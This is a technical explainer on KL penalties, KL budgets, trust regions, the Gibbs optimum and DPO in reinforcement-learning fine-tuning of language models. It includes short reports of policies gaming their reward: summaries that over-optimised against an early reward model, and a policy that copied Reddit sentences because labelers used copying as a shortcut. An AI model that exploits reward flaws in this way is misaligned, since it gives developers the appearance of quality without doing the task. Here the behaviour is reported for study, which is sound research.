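# How KL penalties and other limits on policy search affect reinforcement learning fine-tuning

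## What does it mean to constrain policy search?

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning trains a language model further after it has learned from a large body of text. The model generates responses to prompts, a scoring procedure grades them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers use RL fine-tuning to make chat assistants follow instructions and to improve models at mathematics, programming and tool use. Most recipes also limit how far or how fast the optimiser can change the model. There are several kinds of limit, and people often confuse them, partly because more than one uses KL divergence.

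### The training loop

The model defines a *policy* π, which gives a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. The model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating practice problems for reasoning models, describes a typical training cycle: pick a question, sample a group of candidate solutions from the current policy, run a checker that returns 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and take a gradient step that makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

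The step relies on a formula called the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y|x) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters, r for the reward and J for the expected reward. For each sampled response, the optimiser finds the direction in parameter space that makes that response more likely, and moves along it in proportion to the reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, the raw formula reinforces successes and ignores failures, so most implementations first subtract the group's average reward from each reward. If one of four samples is correct, the average is 0.25, the correct sample gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. A response that the policy never samples gets no weight.

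In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a *reward model*, a second network that learns to predict which response a person would prefer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected more than 64,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts to train such a model (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). A *verifiable reward* comes instead from an automatic check, such as the answer checkers, rule-based evaluators and executable tests listed in *Sparsity Curse* (2026). In both cases, training maximises a *proxy reward*, a score that stands in for the *true reward*, the quality that developers want.

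A policy can score well on a reward model and still write bad summaries. One Reddit post in the summarisation work came from a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics. A policy that had trained too hard against an early reward model began its summary with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and continued in the same style. The summary more or less keeps the gist of the post. Stiennon and colleagues point out that a reward model has limited capacity and is trained on a small number of comparisons from a narrow range of summaries, so at some point its scores stop being a good measure of quality.

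### KL divergence

To limit how far a policy moves, one needs a measure of "far". The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a *reference policy*, π_ref:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

The KL divergence of π from π_ref is the average, over outputs drawn from π, of the log of the ratio of an output's probability under π to its probability under π_ref. It is zero only when the two policies are identical. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

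If a reference policy answers a question with A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time, and training brings the policy to an even split, then KL(π‖π_ref) is 0.5 log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.01), or about 1.61 nats. The reverse, KL(π_ref‖π), is about 0.64 nats. The table also shows the two extreme cases.

| Policy after training | KL(π‖π_ref) | KL(π_ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 50% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
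| A always | 0.01 | infinite |
| B always | 4.61 | infinite |

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* follows common usage in calling KL(π‖π_ref) the *reverse* KL. It averages over the new policy's outputs, so it grows large when the policy puts a lot of probability on something the reference rarely produces. The *forward* KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference's outputs and grows large when the policy puts almost no probability on something the reference does produce. Penalties toward a reference model nearly always use the reverse KL, which lets a policy drop a rare answer altogether while raising the KL by only a hundredth of a nat, as the middle row of the table shows.

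If the reference gives an answer with probability p, a policy that always gives that answer has a KL divergence of log(1/p) nats from the reference, which is log 100 in the last row. The divergence is infinite when p is zero, so theoretical work such as *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) assumes a reference that gives every response positive probability.

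Computing the reverse KL exactly would require summing over all possible responses, which is infeasible, but it is easy to estimate. The trainer samples a response from the current policy and takes the difference between its log-probabilities under the current policy and the reference model. This difference is a sum of one term per token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the reward model's score is given at the end of the response and the KL penalty is applied at each token. Because the terms add up, KL grows with length. A drift of 0.05 nats per token comes to 50 nats over a thousand tokens, so a KL figure is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the responses.

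### Three kinds of limit

The classic way to constrain RL fine-tuning subtracts a penalty from the reward:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The reference is a fixed model, usually the one that training starts from. The *penalty weight* β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the reference. In the two-answer example, suppose B has a reward of 1 and A has a reward of 0. Raising B's probability from 1% to 50% increases the expected reward by 0.49 and adds a penalty of 1.61β. At β = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.16, so the change improves the objective, but at β = 1 the penalty is 1.61, far more than the gain. The best policy under this objective is exactly the *Gibbs policy*, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and then normalizes.

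Developers can also set a *KL budget* K, a cap on the total divergence, and let β vary to meet it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. Some of its experiments therefore used a controller that raised β by up to 2% per step when KL was above a target and lowered it when KL was below. Whether β is fixed or varies, the reference stays the same for the whole run.

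A *trust region* limits how far a single update can move the policy from the recent version that produced the current batch of data. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so trainers often take several gradient steps on each batch, and after the first step the data come from a slightly outdated policy. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to weight each output by its *importance ratio* (its probability under the policy in training, divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it) and clip the objective to keep updates small and training stable. PPO and GRPO, the two best-known algorithms in this area, both use versions of this approach.

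A trust region does not cap the total distance a policy can move, because the region's centre moves with every new batch. For example, if no update may multiply an answer's probability by more than 1.2, an answer that starts at 1% can still pass 50% after 22 updates. This limit slows the policy's change and may affect where a finite run ends up. Unlike a penalty toward a fixed reference, however, it does not change the definition of the best policy.

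*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) drew this distinction early on. It built on Ψ-learning, an older method that penalised divergence from the previous iteration's policy, and so took cautious steps but still solved the original reward problem. Another older method, G-learning, penalised divergence from a uniform policy. *Sequence Tutor* instead penalised divergence from a pretrained model, a small change to the algebra that greatly changes the outcome.

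Many training runs use both limits at once. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, write out a variant of PPO whose objective contains

− λ KL(π_old‖π) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where π_old is the policy that gathered the data. (Their symbols are β for the λ here and τ for the β.) The λ term is the trust region and its anchor moves. The β term ties the policy to the fixed reference. The directions differ too: forward in the first term, reverse in the second.

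The *policy class*, the set of policies that the trainable parameters can express, limits policy search even without a penalty. Developers often narrow the class by freezing most of a model's weights and training a small add-on. As an extreme case, suppose a model's only trainable number sets the chance of answering "yes", and that chance is the same for every prompt. If "yes" is right for half of the prompts, the model scores 50% whatever the number. Setting the KL coefficient β to zero or running more updates won't help, because the class is fixed once the developer has chosen the architecture and the trainable weights. Which policy training finds within the class is a separate question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, also separates what a network can represent from what gradient methods reach.

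### How the penalty became standard

KL penalties of this type come from a branch of control theory called KL control. Jaques and colleagues applied the idea to pretrained sequence models. They trained a recurrent network on melodies, kept a fixed copy as the reference, and then fine-tuned the network using RL with rules of music theory as the reward. They did not trust their hand-written rules to capture what makes a melody pleasant, so they wanted the network to keep most of what it had learned from data. They used the same method for strings that encode drug-like molecules.

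Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and replaced the hand-written rules with a reward model. After only 5,000 human comparisons, labellers preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. They held KL near 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for description, over continuations of about two dozen tokens. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters with a penalty on divergence from a supervised summarisation model. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

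In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to general instruction-following. They trained InstructGPT with PPO, a reward model and a per-token KL penalty, which was by then an ordinary part of RLHF. Their labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

At first, training on verifiable rewards inherited the KL penalty toward the base model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that GRPO, the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, optimises expected reward with this penalty, and that some later authors advocate dropping it. Several prominent developers have done so. In a 2026 lecture, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert lists GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 among the recipes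 without the penalty. These recipes still limit how far the policy in training drifts from the policy that samples the data, as trust-region methods do.

### Reasons for a limit, and the worry about it

Authors most often say they constrain the policy because the reward cannot be trusted far from the reference. A reward model learns from outputs that resemble the reference's, and Ziegler and colleagues wanted to keep the policy within the range where the reward is valid. Only a fixed anchor helps with this, since a trust region moves with the policy and lets it drift any distance in small steps. In their style tasks, labelers judged sentiment or descriptiveness, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty rather than the reward to keep the text coherent and on topic. Stiennon and colleagues add that the penalty works as an entropy bonus, which discourages the policy from collapsing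 onto a single kind of output.

Keeping a policy close to the reference model is a crude safeguard. In the summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, a model tuned with a KL penalty copied whole sentences from Reddit posts 71% of the time, and labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The starting model already copied occasionally, so a policy could exploit this shortcut without moving far from that model.

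A separate reason to constrain policy search is to keep training stable. This is mostly an argument for trust regions, which limit how far each update can move the policy. A batch of samples reflects the policy that produced it, so after a large update it is no longer a reliable basis for further updates.

The third reason is to preserve abilities that the reward does not measure. The KL penalty has had mixed success at this from the start. The InstructGPT models trained with PPO and a KL penalty still did worse than GPT-3 on some reading-comprehension tests, a commonsense test and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing in updates on pretraining text. One likely explanation is that the penalty is averaged over the prompts used in RL, so behaviour on other kinds of prompt can change without increasing the penalty.

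However, a limit can rule out better policies along with worse ones. Suppose that the reference finds the correct solution to a hard problem once in a million attempts. A policy that always produces that solution has a KL divergence from the reference of log(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 1.38, more than the reward of 1 for being right, so the penalised objective ranks this policy below the unchanged reference. The penalty depends only on how far the policy moved, not on whether it learned a real skill or a trick that fools the reward model. Loosening the limit also has drawbacks. Ziegler and colleagues found that policies with more room to move earned more reward but wrote less natural text. In TMax, a 2026 recipe for agents that operate a computer terminal, Lambert and his co-authors found that a small KL penalty made training collapse less severe but lowered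 the reward, and they chose β = 0.

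## Which policy does a KL penalty aim for?

The Gibbs policy is the best policy under the penalised objective. Its formula applies to each prompt separately, so the notation can omit the prompt x.

### Deriving the optimum

Written as a sum over possible outputs, the objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ]

The probabilities must sum to 1. *Learning When to Think* (2026), a paper on when vision-language models should reason at length, handles this with a Lagrange multiplier λ. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

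r(y) − β [ log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) + 1 ] + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every output, log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must equal r(y)/β plus a constant. Exponentiating gives the Gibbs policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see that this point is the maximum, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, and put that back into the objective. The reference policy cancels, leaving

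J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a similar proof. The identity also implies, as *PoEM* (2026) points out, that a policy falls short of the best penalised objective by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*. Maximising reward with a KL penalty therefore means matching the distribution π*. The trainer can't simply compute π*, because Z is a sum over every possible response.

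Only the ratio r/β appears in the formula. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and adding a constant to every reward has no effect. A value of β therefore means little unless we know the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference's outputs, then used β = 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit summaries. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT did best with values around 0.01 to 0.02 and poorly with 0 or 2.

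The target policy π* depends on both the reference policy and the reward. An output that the reference never produces also has probability zero under π*, and equally rewarded outputs keep their relative probabilities from the reference. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) varies both the reference and the reward. If the reference is the base model with its probabilities raised to a power α and renormalised, the target becomes proportional to π_base(y)^α exp(r(y)/β), which for α above 1 favours outputs that were already likely under the base model. With no KL penalty (β = 0), the reference has no effect on the target, and any policy that produces only highest-reward outputs is optimal.

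The formula also shows why keeping the reference fixed matters. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, penalises divergence from the policy that sampled the data, and the best policy for one step is again a Gibbs policy. But if every round solves its problem exactly and the next round uses the result as its reference, the exponents add. After k rounds the policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(k r(y)/β), the same as after one round with penalty weight β/k. With β = 1 and a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise, a right answer that starts at 1% probability reaches 2.7% after one round and 99.6% after ten.

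### Right and wrong answers

Suppose a correct answer has a reward of 1, a wrong answer has a reward of 0, and the reference is correct with probability p. Then Z is 1 − p + p exp(1/β), which is the simplest case of a formula that *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives for several attempts per question. The optimum is correct with probability

μ = p exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p exp(1/β))

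In terms of odds, the rule is simpler still. The optimum multiplies the reference's odds of being correct by exp(1/β), whatever the question.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Correct, from p = 1% | KL (nats) | Correct, from p = one in a million | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 0.08 | 0.0007% | under 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 2.09 | 0.015% | under 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 4.56 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
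| 0.05 | 485 million | nearly 100% | 4.61 | 99.8% | 13.77 |

Halving β squares the multiplier, so as β falls, the optimal policy changes abruptly from hardly ever right to almost always right. It is right half the time when β is about 1/log(1/p), which is 0.22 for the 1% answer and 0.072 for the one-in-a-million answer. At β = 0.1, a policy trained to the optimum would get the first question right almost every time but still fail the second 98% of the time. More training would not help, because the policy would already maximize the objective.

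### The Bayesian reading

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the Gibbs formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. In the paper's example, r(y) is the log of the probability that a text y is inoffensive. With β = 1, exp(r(y)) is that probability, and π* is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive. A text with a 90% chance of being inoffensive gets nine times the weight of one with a 10% chance. At β = 0.5 the probability is squared, so the first text gets 81 times the weight, as if two independent judges had each approved it.

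Korbak and colleagues assume in their proof that rewards are never positive, because probabilities can't exceed 1. This assumption doesn't exclude any bounded reward, since subtracting a constant from the reward leaves π* unchanged. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the equivalence for any β and without the assumption about signs. Under this equivalence, a stronger penalty corresponds to giving the evidence less weight, so the model updates less, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes.

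Korbak and colleagues use this reading to argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from exploiting errors in the reward. They add that methods that match a target distribution without RL also work well, so they attribute the success of KL-penalised RL to this matching.

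The identity can't settle this, since it shows that the two descriptions have the same optimum. Whether collapse is bad depends on the task. Someone who wants a single correct proof may not mind a model that always gives the same one. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this for tasks such as translation, but reply that a full distribution also lets developers measure the model's uncertainty. A harder problem for the Bayesian reading is that most reward models are not calibrated to give log-probabilities. Their scores can be treated as evidence only after someone picks β, and Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little guidance on such choices.

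More usefully, they separate choosing a target from approximating it. If the only requirement is that a text contain no swear words, a developer could sample from the target by drawing texts from the reference model and discarding those that fail. RL trains a network to approximate the same target without discarding any texts. A bad result may therefore come from a badly chosen target or from a poor approximation of a good one, and the two problems have different remedies.

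### The cost in reward

A penalty usually means giving up some reward. The loss has a simple upper bound. Let y* be the output with the highest reward. A policy that always produces y* has a KL divergence of log(1/π_ref(y*)) from the reference, so its penalised objective is r(y*) − β log(1/π_ref(y*)). The Gibbs policy does at least as well on the penalised objective. Its expected reward is at least as high as its penalised objective, because the penalty is never negative. Therefore

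E_π*[r] ≥ r(y*) − β log(1/π_ref(y*))

and the optimum falls short of the best output by at most β log(1/π_ref(y*)).

This version of the bound can be too loose to be useful for long responses. A 200-token solution whose tokens each have a probability of 0.7 has a log(1/π_ref) of about 71 nats, which at β = 0.1 allows a shortfall of 7.1, even if the reward only ranges from 0 to 1. But many responses are usually equally good, and the same proof works for the whole set of best responses, with the set's total probability in place of π_ref(y*). If 1% of the reference's responses are correct, the log term is log 100, or about 4.6 nats, however long the responses are.

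For the 1% question at β = 0.1, the bound allows a shortfall of up to 0.46, but the true shortfall is less than 0.005. For the one-in-a-million question, the bound is above 1, so it rules nothing out, and the optimum does miss almost all of the reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, the bound is informative only when β is below 1/log(1/p), which is also roughly where the optimum starts to be right more often than wrong.

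The bound guarantees a shortfall of at most ε only if β is at most ε/log(1/p). *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) similarly requires a weight of order ε, and warns that such a weak penalty also allows good responses to become rarer during training. The requirement is strict because it must cover rewards that differ only slightly. When the rewards for right and wrong answers differ by a full point, β can be much larger. Starting from p = 1%, a β of about 0.11, fifty times the bound's 0.002, reduces the shortfall to 0.01.

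A policy can do well on the penalised objective without earning a high reward. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives the same caution about algorithms that learn quickly by the penalised measure. The one-in-a-million question at β = 0.1 is an extreme case. The best possible penalised objective there is β log Z, or about 0.002. The untrained reference scores almost zero, so it is within about 0.002 of the best possible value even though it almost never answers correctly.

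The bound depends on *coverage*, the amount of probability that the reference gives to the outputs a better policy would produce. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) define a coverage coefficient as the largest value of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over all prompts and responses, so a low coefficient means good coverage. They interpret it as roughly the number of responses needed from the reference to get a high reward by chance, and prove that it also limits how fast sampling-based algorithms can reach π*. For the 1% question at β = 0.1, the coefficient is 99.6, close to the expected 100 draws.

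The coefficient changes with β because this definition compares the reference with π*. For the one-in-a-million question, it is about 21,600 at β = 0.1 and nearly a million at β = 0.05. The reference is equally poor in both cases, but the coefficient is lower at β = 0.1 because the target there gives the correct answer little probability. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) instead uses the χ² divergence, which equals the mean of π*/π_ref over outputs from π*, minus 1. Averaging makes this measure less sensitive to a single response with an extreme ratio.

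A smaller β lets the target policy reach a higher expected reward, but also makes it more sensitive to errors in the reward. Suppose a proxy reward differs from the true reward by at most ε on every response. A calculation in *PoEM* implies that the optimum for the proxy is within ε²/(2β²) nats of the optimum for the true reward. With ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.125 nats at β = 0.1 and 12.5 nats at β = 0.01. It holds only if the error is at most ε on all responses, including those the reference policy rarely produces.

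### Penalties and budgets

With a KL budget K, the developer maximises E[r] over all policies with KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ K. The standard method introduces a multiplier β and maximises E[r] − β(KL(π‖π_ref) − K). For a given β, βK is constant, so this is equivalent to the penalised problem. Because expected reward is linear in π and KL divergence is convex, each budget that binds corresponds to some β, and the best policy within the budget is the Gibbs policy for that β. If the budget is large enough to allow a policy that always gives a best answer, it does not bind and β is zero.

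The multiplier has a concrete meaning. It is the extra reward that the optimum would gain per extra nat of budget. With rewards of 0 and 1, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows that reaching a success rate μ costs as much KL as changing a coin that lands heads with probability p into one that lands heads with probability μ:

K = μ log(μ/p) + (1 − μ) log( (1 − μ)/(1 − p) )

The KL columns of the table follow from this formula. On the 1% question, a KL budget of 2.09 nats allows 60% success, and 5 nats is more than 100% success requires. On the one-in-a-million question, 5 nats allows 41% success.

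The equivalence concerns the average KL over all prompts. With a single β, the policy moves furthest on the prompts where moving raises reward the most, so the KL can be very uneven across prompts. Suppose the training set consists of the two questions in equal numbers. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy has a KL of 4.56 nats on the easier question and 0.19 on the harder one, an average of 2.38, and is right 51% of the time overall. If each question instead had its own cap of 2.38 nats, the best policy would be right 66% of the time on the easier question and 21% on the harder one, or 43% overall. A shared penalty gets more reward for the same average KL, but it leaves the policy nearly unchanged on the harder question.

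Near the reference, the gain in reward is roughly proportional to the square root of the KL budget. If rewards have a standard deviation of σ on the reference's outputs, then for large β the Gibbs policy gains about σ²/β in reward, and its KL divergence from the reference, K, is about σ²/(2β²) nats. Eliminating β gives a gain of about σ√(2K). Korbak and colleagues list as unexplained an earlier finding of roughly the same relationship in RLHF. The Gibbs formula at least partly explains it for runs that stay close to the reference or whose rewards follow a bell curve.

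*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) formulates the usual penalty as a hard cap on KL and argues that it excludes good policies far from the reference. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was fine-tuned with a fixed-reference penalty, KL levelled off early and so did the reward. Without any constraint, the reward rose and then collapsed. The plateau is consistent with the paper's argument, but any fixed β produces one, because π* is a finite distance from the reference. A smaller β would put the plateau at a higher KL, so this comparison can't show that every penalty would block the better policy.

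In practice nobody knows in advance which β corresponds to a given budget. The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used finds it during training. At each step t it computes the relative error and adjusts β:

e_t = clip( (KL(π_t‖π_ref) − K)/K, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_{t+1} = β_t (1 + 0.1 e_t)

While KL stays 20% or more above the target, β doubles every 35 steps. Unlike a true cap, the controller also keeps lowering β while KL is below the target, which pushes the policy to use the whole KL budget. A cap would let the policy stay below the limit if it could get all the available reward there. When the proxy reward is unreliable, it may be better to leave some of the budget unused.

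A policy held at a target KL can still earn less reward than the best policy at that KL. Ziegler and colleagues checked this on a task with a known reward, the log odds that a sentiment classifier gave to a text being positive. They drew many continuations from the reference model and reweighted them by exp(r/β) to estimate how much reward the Gibbs policy would get. After 2 million training samples, PPO's policies earned clearly less reward than the estimated optimum for their KL, and longer training closed most of the gap. Ziegler and colleagues could not make the comparison at large KL, because reweighting would have taken too many samples.

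### Learning from preferences without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, run the Gibbs formula backwards. Any policy π can be the optimum for some reward, namely

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The prompt is back in the notation because Z differs between prompts. It is too expensive to compute, but preference data make it unnecessary. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Both responses answer the same prompt, so the β log Z(x) terms cancel in the subtraction. What remains is a loss that depends only on the policy and the reference:

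L(π) = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

Here y_w is the response the person preferred and y_l is the other one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises this loss on a fixed set of comparisons. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, with more weight on pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly. DPO uses no separate reward model, and the policy generates no text during training. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO controlled sentiment better than RLHF with PPO, and matched or improved on it in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

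DPO has no explicit KL term, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit in the reference model, and β still sets its strength. If people prefer one response to another 90% of the time, the two responses' rewards differ by log 9, or about 2.2, under the Bradley–Terry model. At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the preferred response over the other by 9. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 9 to the tenth power, about 3.5 billion, which turns a 90% preference into near certainty.

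The limit is weaker still if the data contain only one judgment for each pair. For any positive β, the loss then keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios widens, and only early stopping or the model's limited flexibility keeps the gap from growing. The loss also evaluates the policy only on responses in the dataset, whereas KL(π‖π_ref) is an average over responses sampled from the current policy. DPO and penalised RL therefore share an optimum when Bradley–Terry holds and the comparisons are plentiful and varied enough to determine the reward, but they can lead to different policies with a finite dataset.

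## Does the penalty make the optimum easier to reach?

The Gibbs formula gives the optimum of KL-penalised training but not how long training takes to reach it. Several theorems show that a penalty speeds up convergence, sometimes enormously, but they concern convergence to the penalised optimum, which can be much closer to the starting policy than the policy with the highest reward is. The case of a question with two possible answers can be solved by hand and shows most of what the theorems describe.

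### Two answers

Suppose the better answer earns Δ more reward than the other. Let θ be the *logit gap*, the log of the better answer's odds, so that the policy gives this answer with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). Training starts at the reference policy, whose gap is θ₀ and whose probability is p₀. Apart from a constant, the penalised objective is

J(θ) = pΔ − β [ p log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log( (1 − p)/(1 − p₀) ) ]

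Raising θ increases p at the rate p(1 − p). Raising p increases the expected reward at the rate Δ, and increases the KL divergence at the rate log(p/(1 − p)) − log(p₀/(1 − p₀)), which is just θ − θ₀. By the chain rule,

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p) [ Δ − β(θ − θ₀) ]

The bracket reaches zero at θ* = θ₀ + Δ/β, which is the Gibbs policy again. Without a penalty, the bracket is always Δ, so the gap never stops growing.

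Suppose training follows the gradient in small steps, and let t be the number of steps times the learning rate. Without a penalty, once p is close to 1, the gap θ grows at a rate of about Δ exp(−θ). The solution is θ ≈ log(Δt), which leaves a reward shortfall of about 1/t, so cutting the shortfall to a tenth takes ten times as long. With a penalty, the bracketed term near the optimum is β times the remaining distance, so the distance to θ* shrinks like exp(−βp*(1 − p*)t), where p* is the optimum's success rate. This is called *linear convergence*, meaning that each step removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error.

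That fraction can be tiny. For small β, p*(1 − p*) shrinks roughly like exp(−Δ/β), so a modest cut in β can slow the final approach to the optimum by orders of magnitude. The table uses Δ = 1 and p₀ = 1%, and shows the time t each method needs to reduce the remaining distance by a factor of 2.7 when it is near the optimum.

| β | Correct at the optimum | Plain gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
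| 0.5 | 6.9% | 31 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 21 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 2,245 | 10 |
| 0.05 | nearly 100% | 98 million | 20 |

The penalty doesn't raise the reward any faster here. While θ is above θ₀, the bracket is smaller with a penalty than without one, so the penalised policy always lags behind. An unpenalised run reaches 99.6% at about t = 340. At that time a run with β = 0.1 is at about 98%, and it will spend thousands more units of time approaching 99.6%. The penalised run has the better theoretical convergence rate because its target is fixed.

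The penalty doesn't help at the start either. At θ = θ₀ the penalty term is zero and the gradient is p₀(1 − p₀)Δ, whatever β is. That is about 0.01 for an answer that starts at 1%, and a millionth for one that starts at one in a million. Without a penalty, the first answer reaches 50% at about t = 108 and the second at about t = 1,000,000. With β = 0.1, the first reaches 50% at about t = 123 and the second never does, because its optimal probability is 2.2%.

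### What the natural gradient changes

Both slow phases come from the factor p(1 − p). When p is near 0 or 1, a change in the logit gap barely changes the policy. The *natural policy gradient* compensates by measuring the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's distribution, rather than by how much it changes the parameters. To do so, it divides the gradient by the Fisher information, which in this example is exactly p(1 − p). What remains is

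dθ/dt = Δ − β(θ − θ₀), with solution θ(t) = θ₀ + (Δ/β)(1 − exp(−βt))

The distance to the optimum now shrinks at rate β from any starting point. Halving β doubles the time instead of multiplying it by thousands, as the last column of the table shows. Without a penalty, the one-in-a-million answer reaches 50% at t = 13.8 instead of t = 1,000,000.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026), a paper on noisy verifiable rewards, derives the same law for questions with many answers. It splits the KL divergence into one term for the total probability of wrong answers and two for how probability is spread among the right answers and among the wrong ones. If the penalty applies only to the first term, it pulls the log-odds between right and wrong answers back toward their reference value at rate β and doesn't change how probability is spread within either group.

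Even with the natural gradient, this example converges faster without the penalty. The gap then grows at a steady rate Δ, and the chance of a wrong answer falls like exp(−Δt). With Δ = 1, that is ten times the penalised rate for β = 0.1. The penalty helps when a guarantee must cover every possible Δ, including very small ones. Starting from even odds, the unpenalised shortfall is Δ/(1 + exp(Δt)), and the worst Δ for a given t leaves a shortfall of about 0.28/t. An unpenalised learner is slow to separate nearly tied answers, which a penalised learner doesn't have to do because its target gives them nearly equal weight.

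### The general theorems

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove the two-answer rates much more generally. They assume a *tabular* policy, with a separate logit for every action in every state, and exact gradients with no sampling noise. For one state and K actions, they bound the unpenalised shortfall by 1/(c²t), where t now counts steps and c is the best action's lowest probability during training. If training starts from a uniform policy, the bound is 5K²/t. They also prove that the shortfall eventually stays above Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards, so the rate can't be faster than 1/t.

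Their penalty is an entropy bonus, which differs from a KL penalty toward the uniform policy only by a constant. With it, the penalised shortfall falls exponentially, at a rate proportional to β (their τ) times the smallest probability that any action has during training. Without a penalty, the gradient near the optimum is proportional to the shortfall, so progress slows as the shortfall shrinks. Convergence is faster with the penalty because the gradient is then proportional to the square root of the shortfall, which is much larger when the shortfall is small.

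One of their examples shows how much the starting point matters. Three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. From starting probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, unpenalised training gets close to the optimum within 100 steps. Swapping the first two probabilities raises this to more than 7,000 steps. The second action is now more likely than the first, so its probability grows first and brings the average reward near 0.9. The best action then improves slowly, because its gradient is its probability multiplied by its advantage over the average, and both are small. These results use exact gradients. Training on samples adds another difficulty, since it may never draw the best action.

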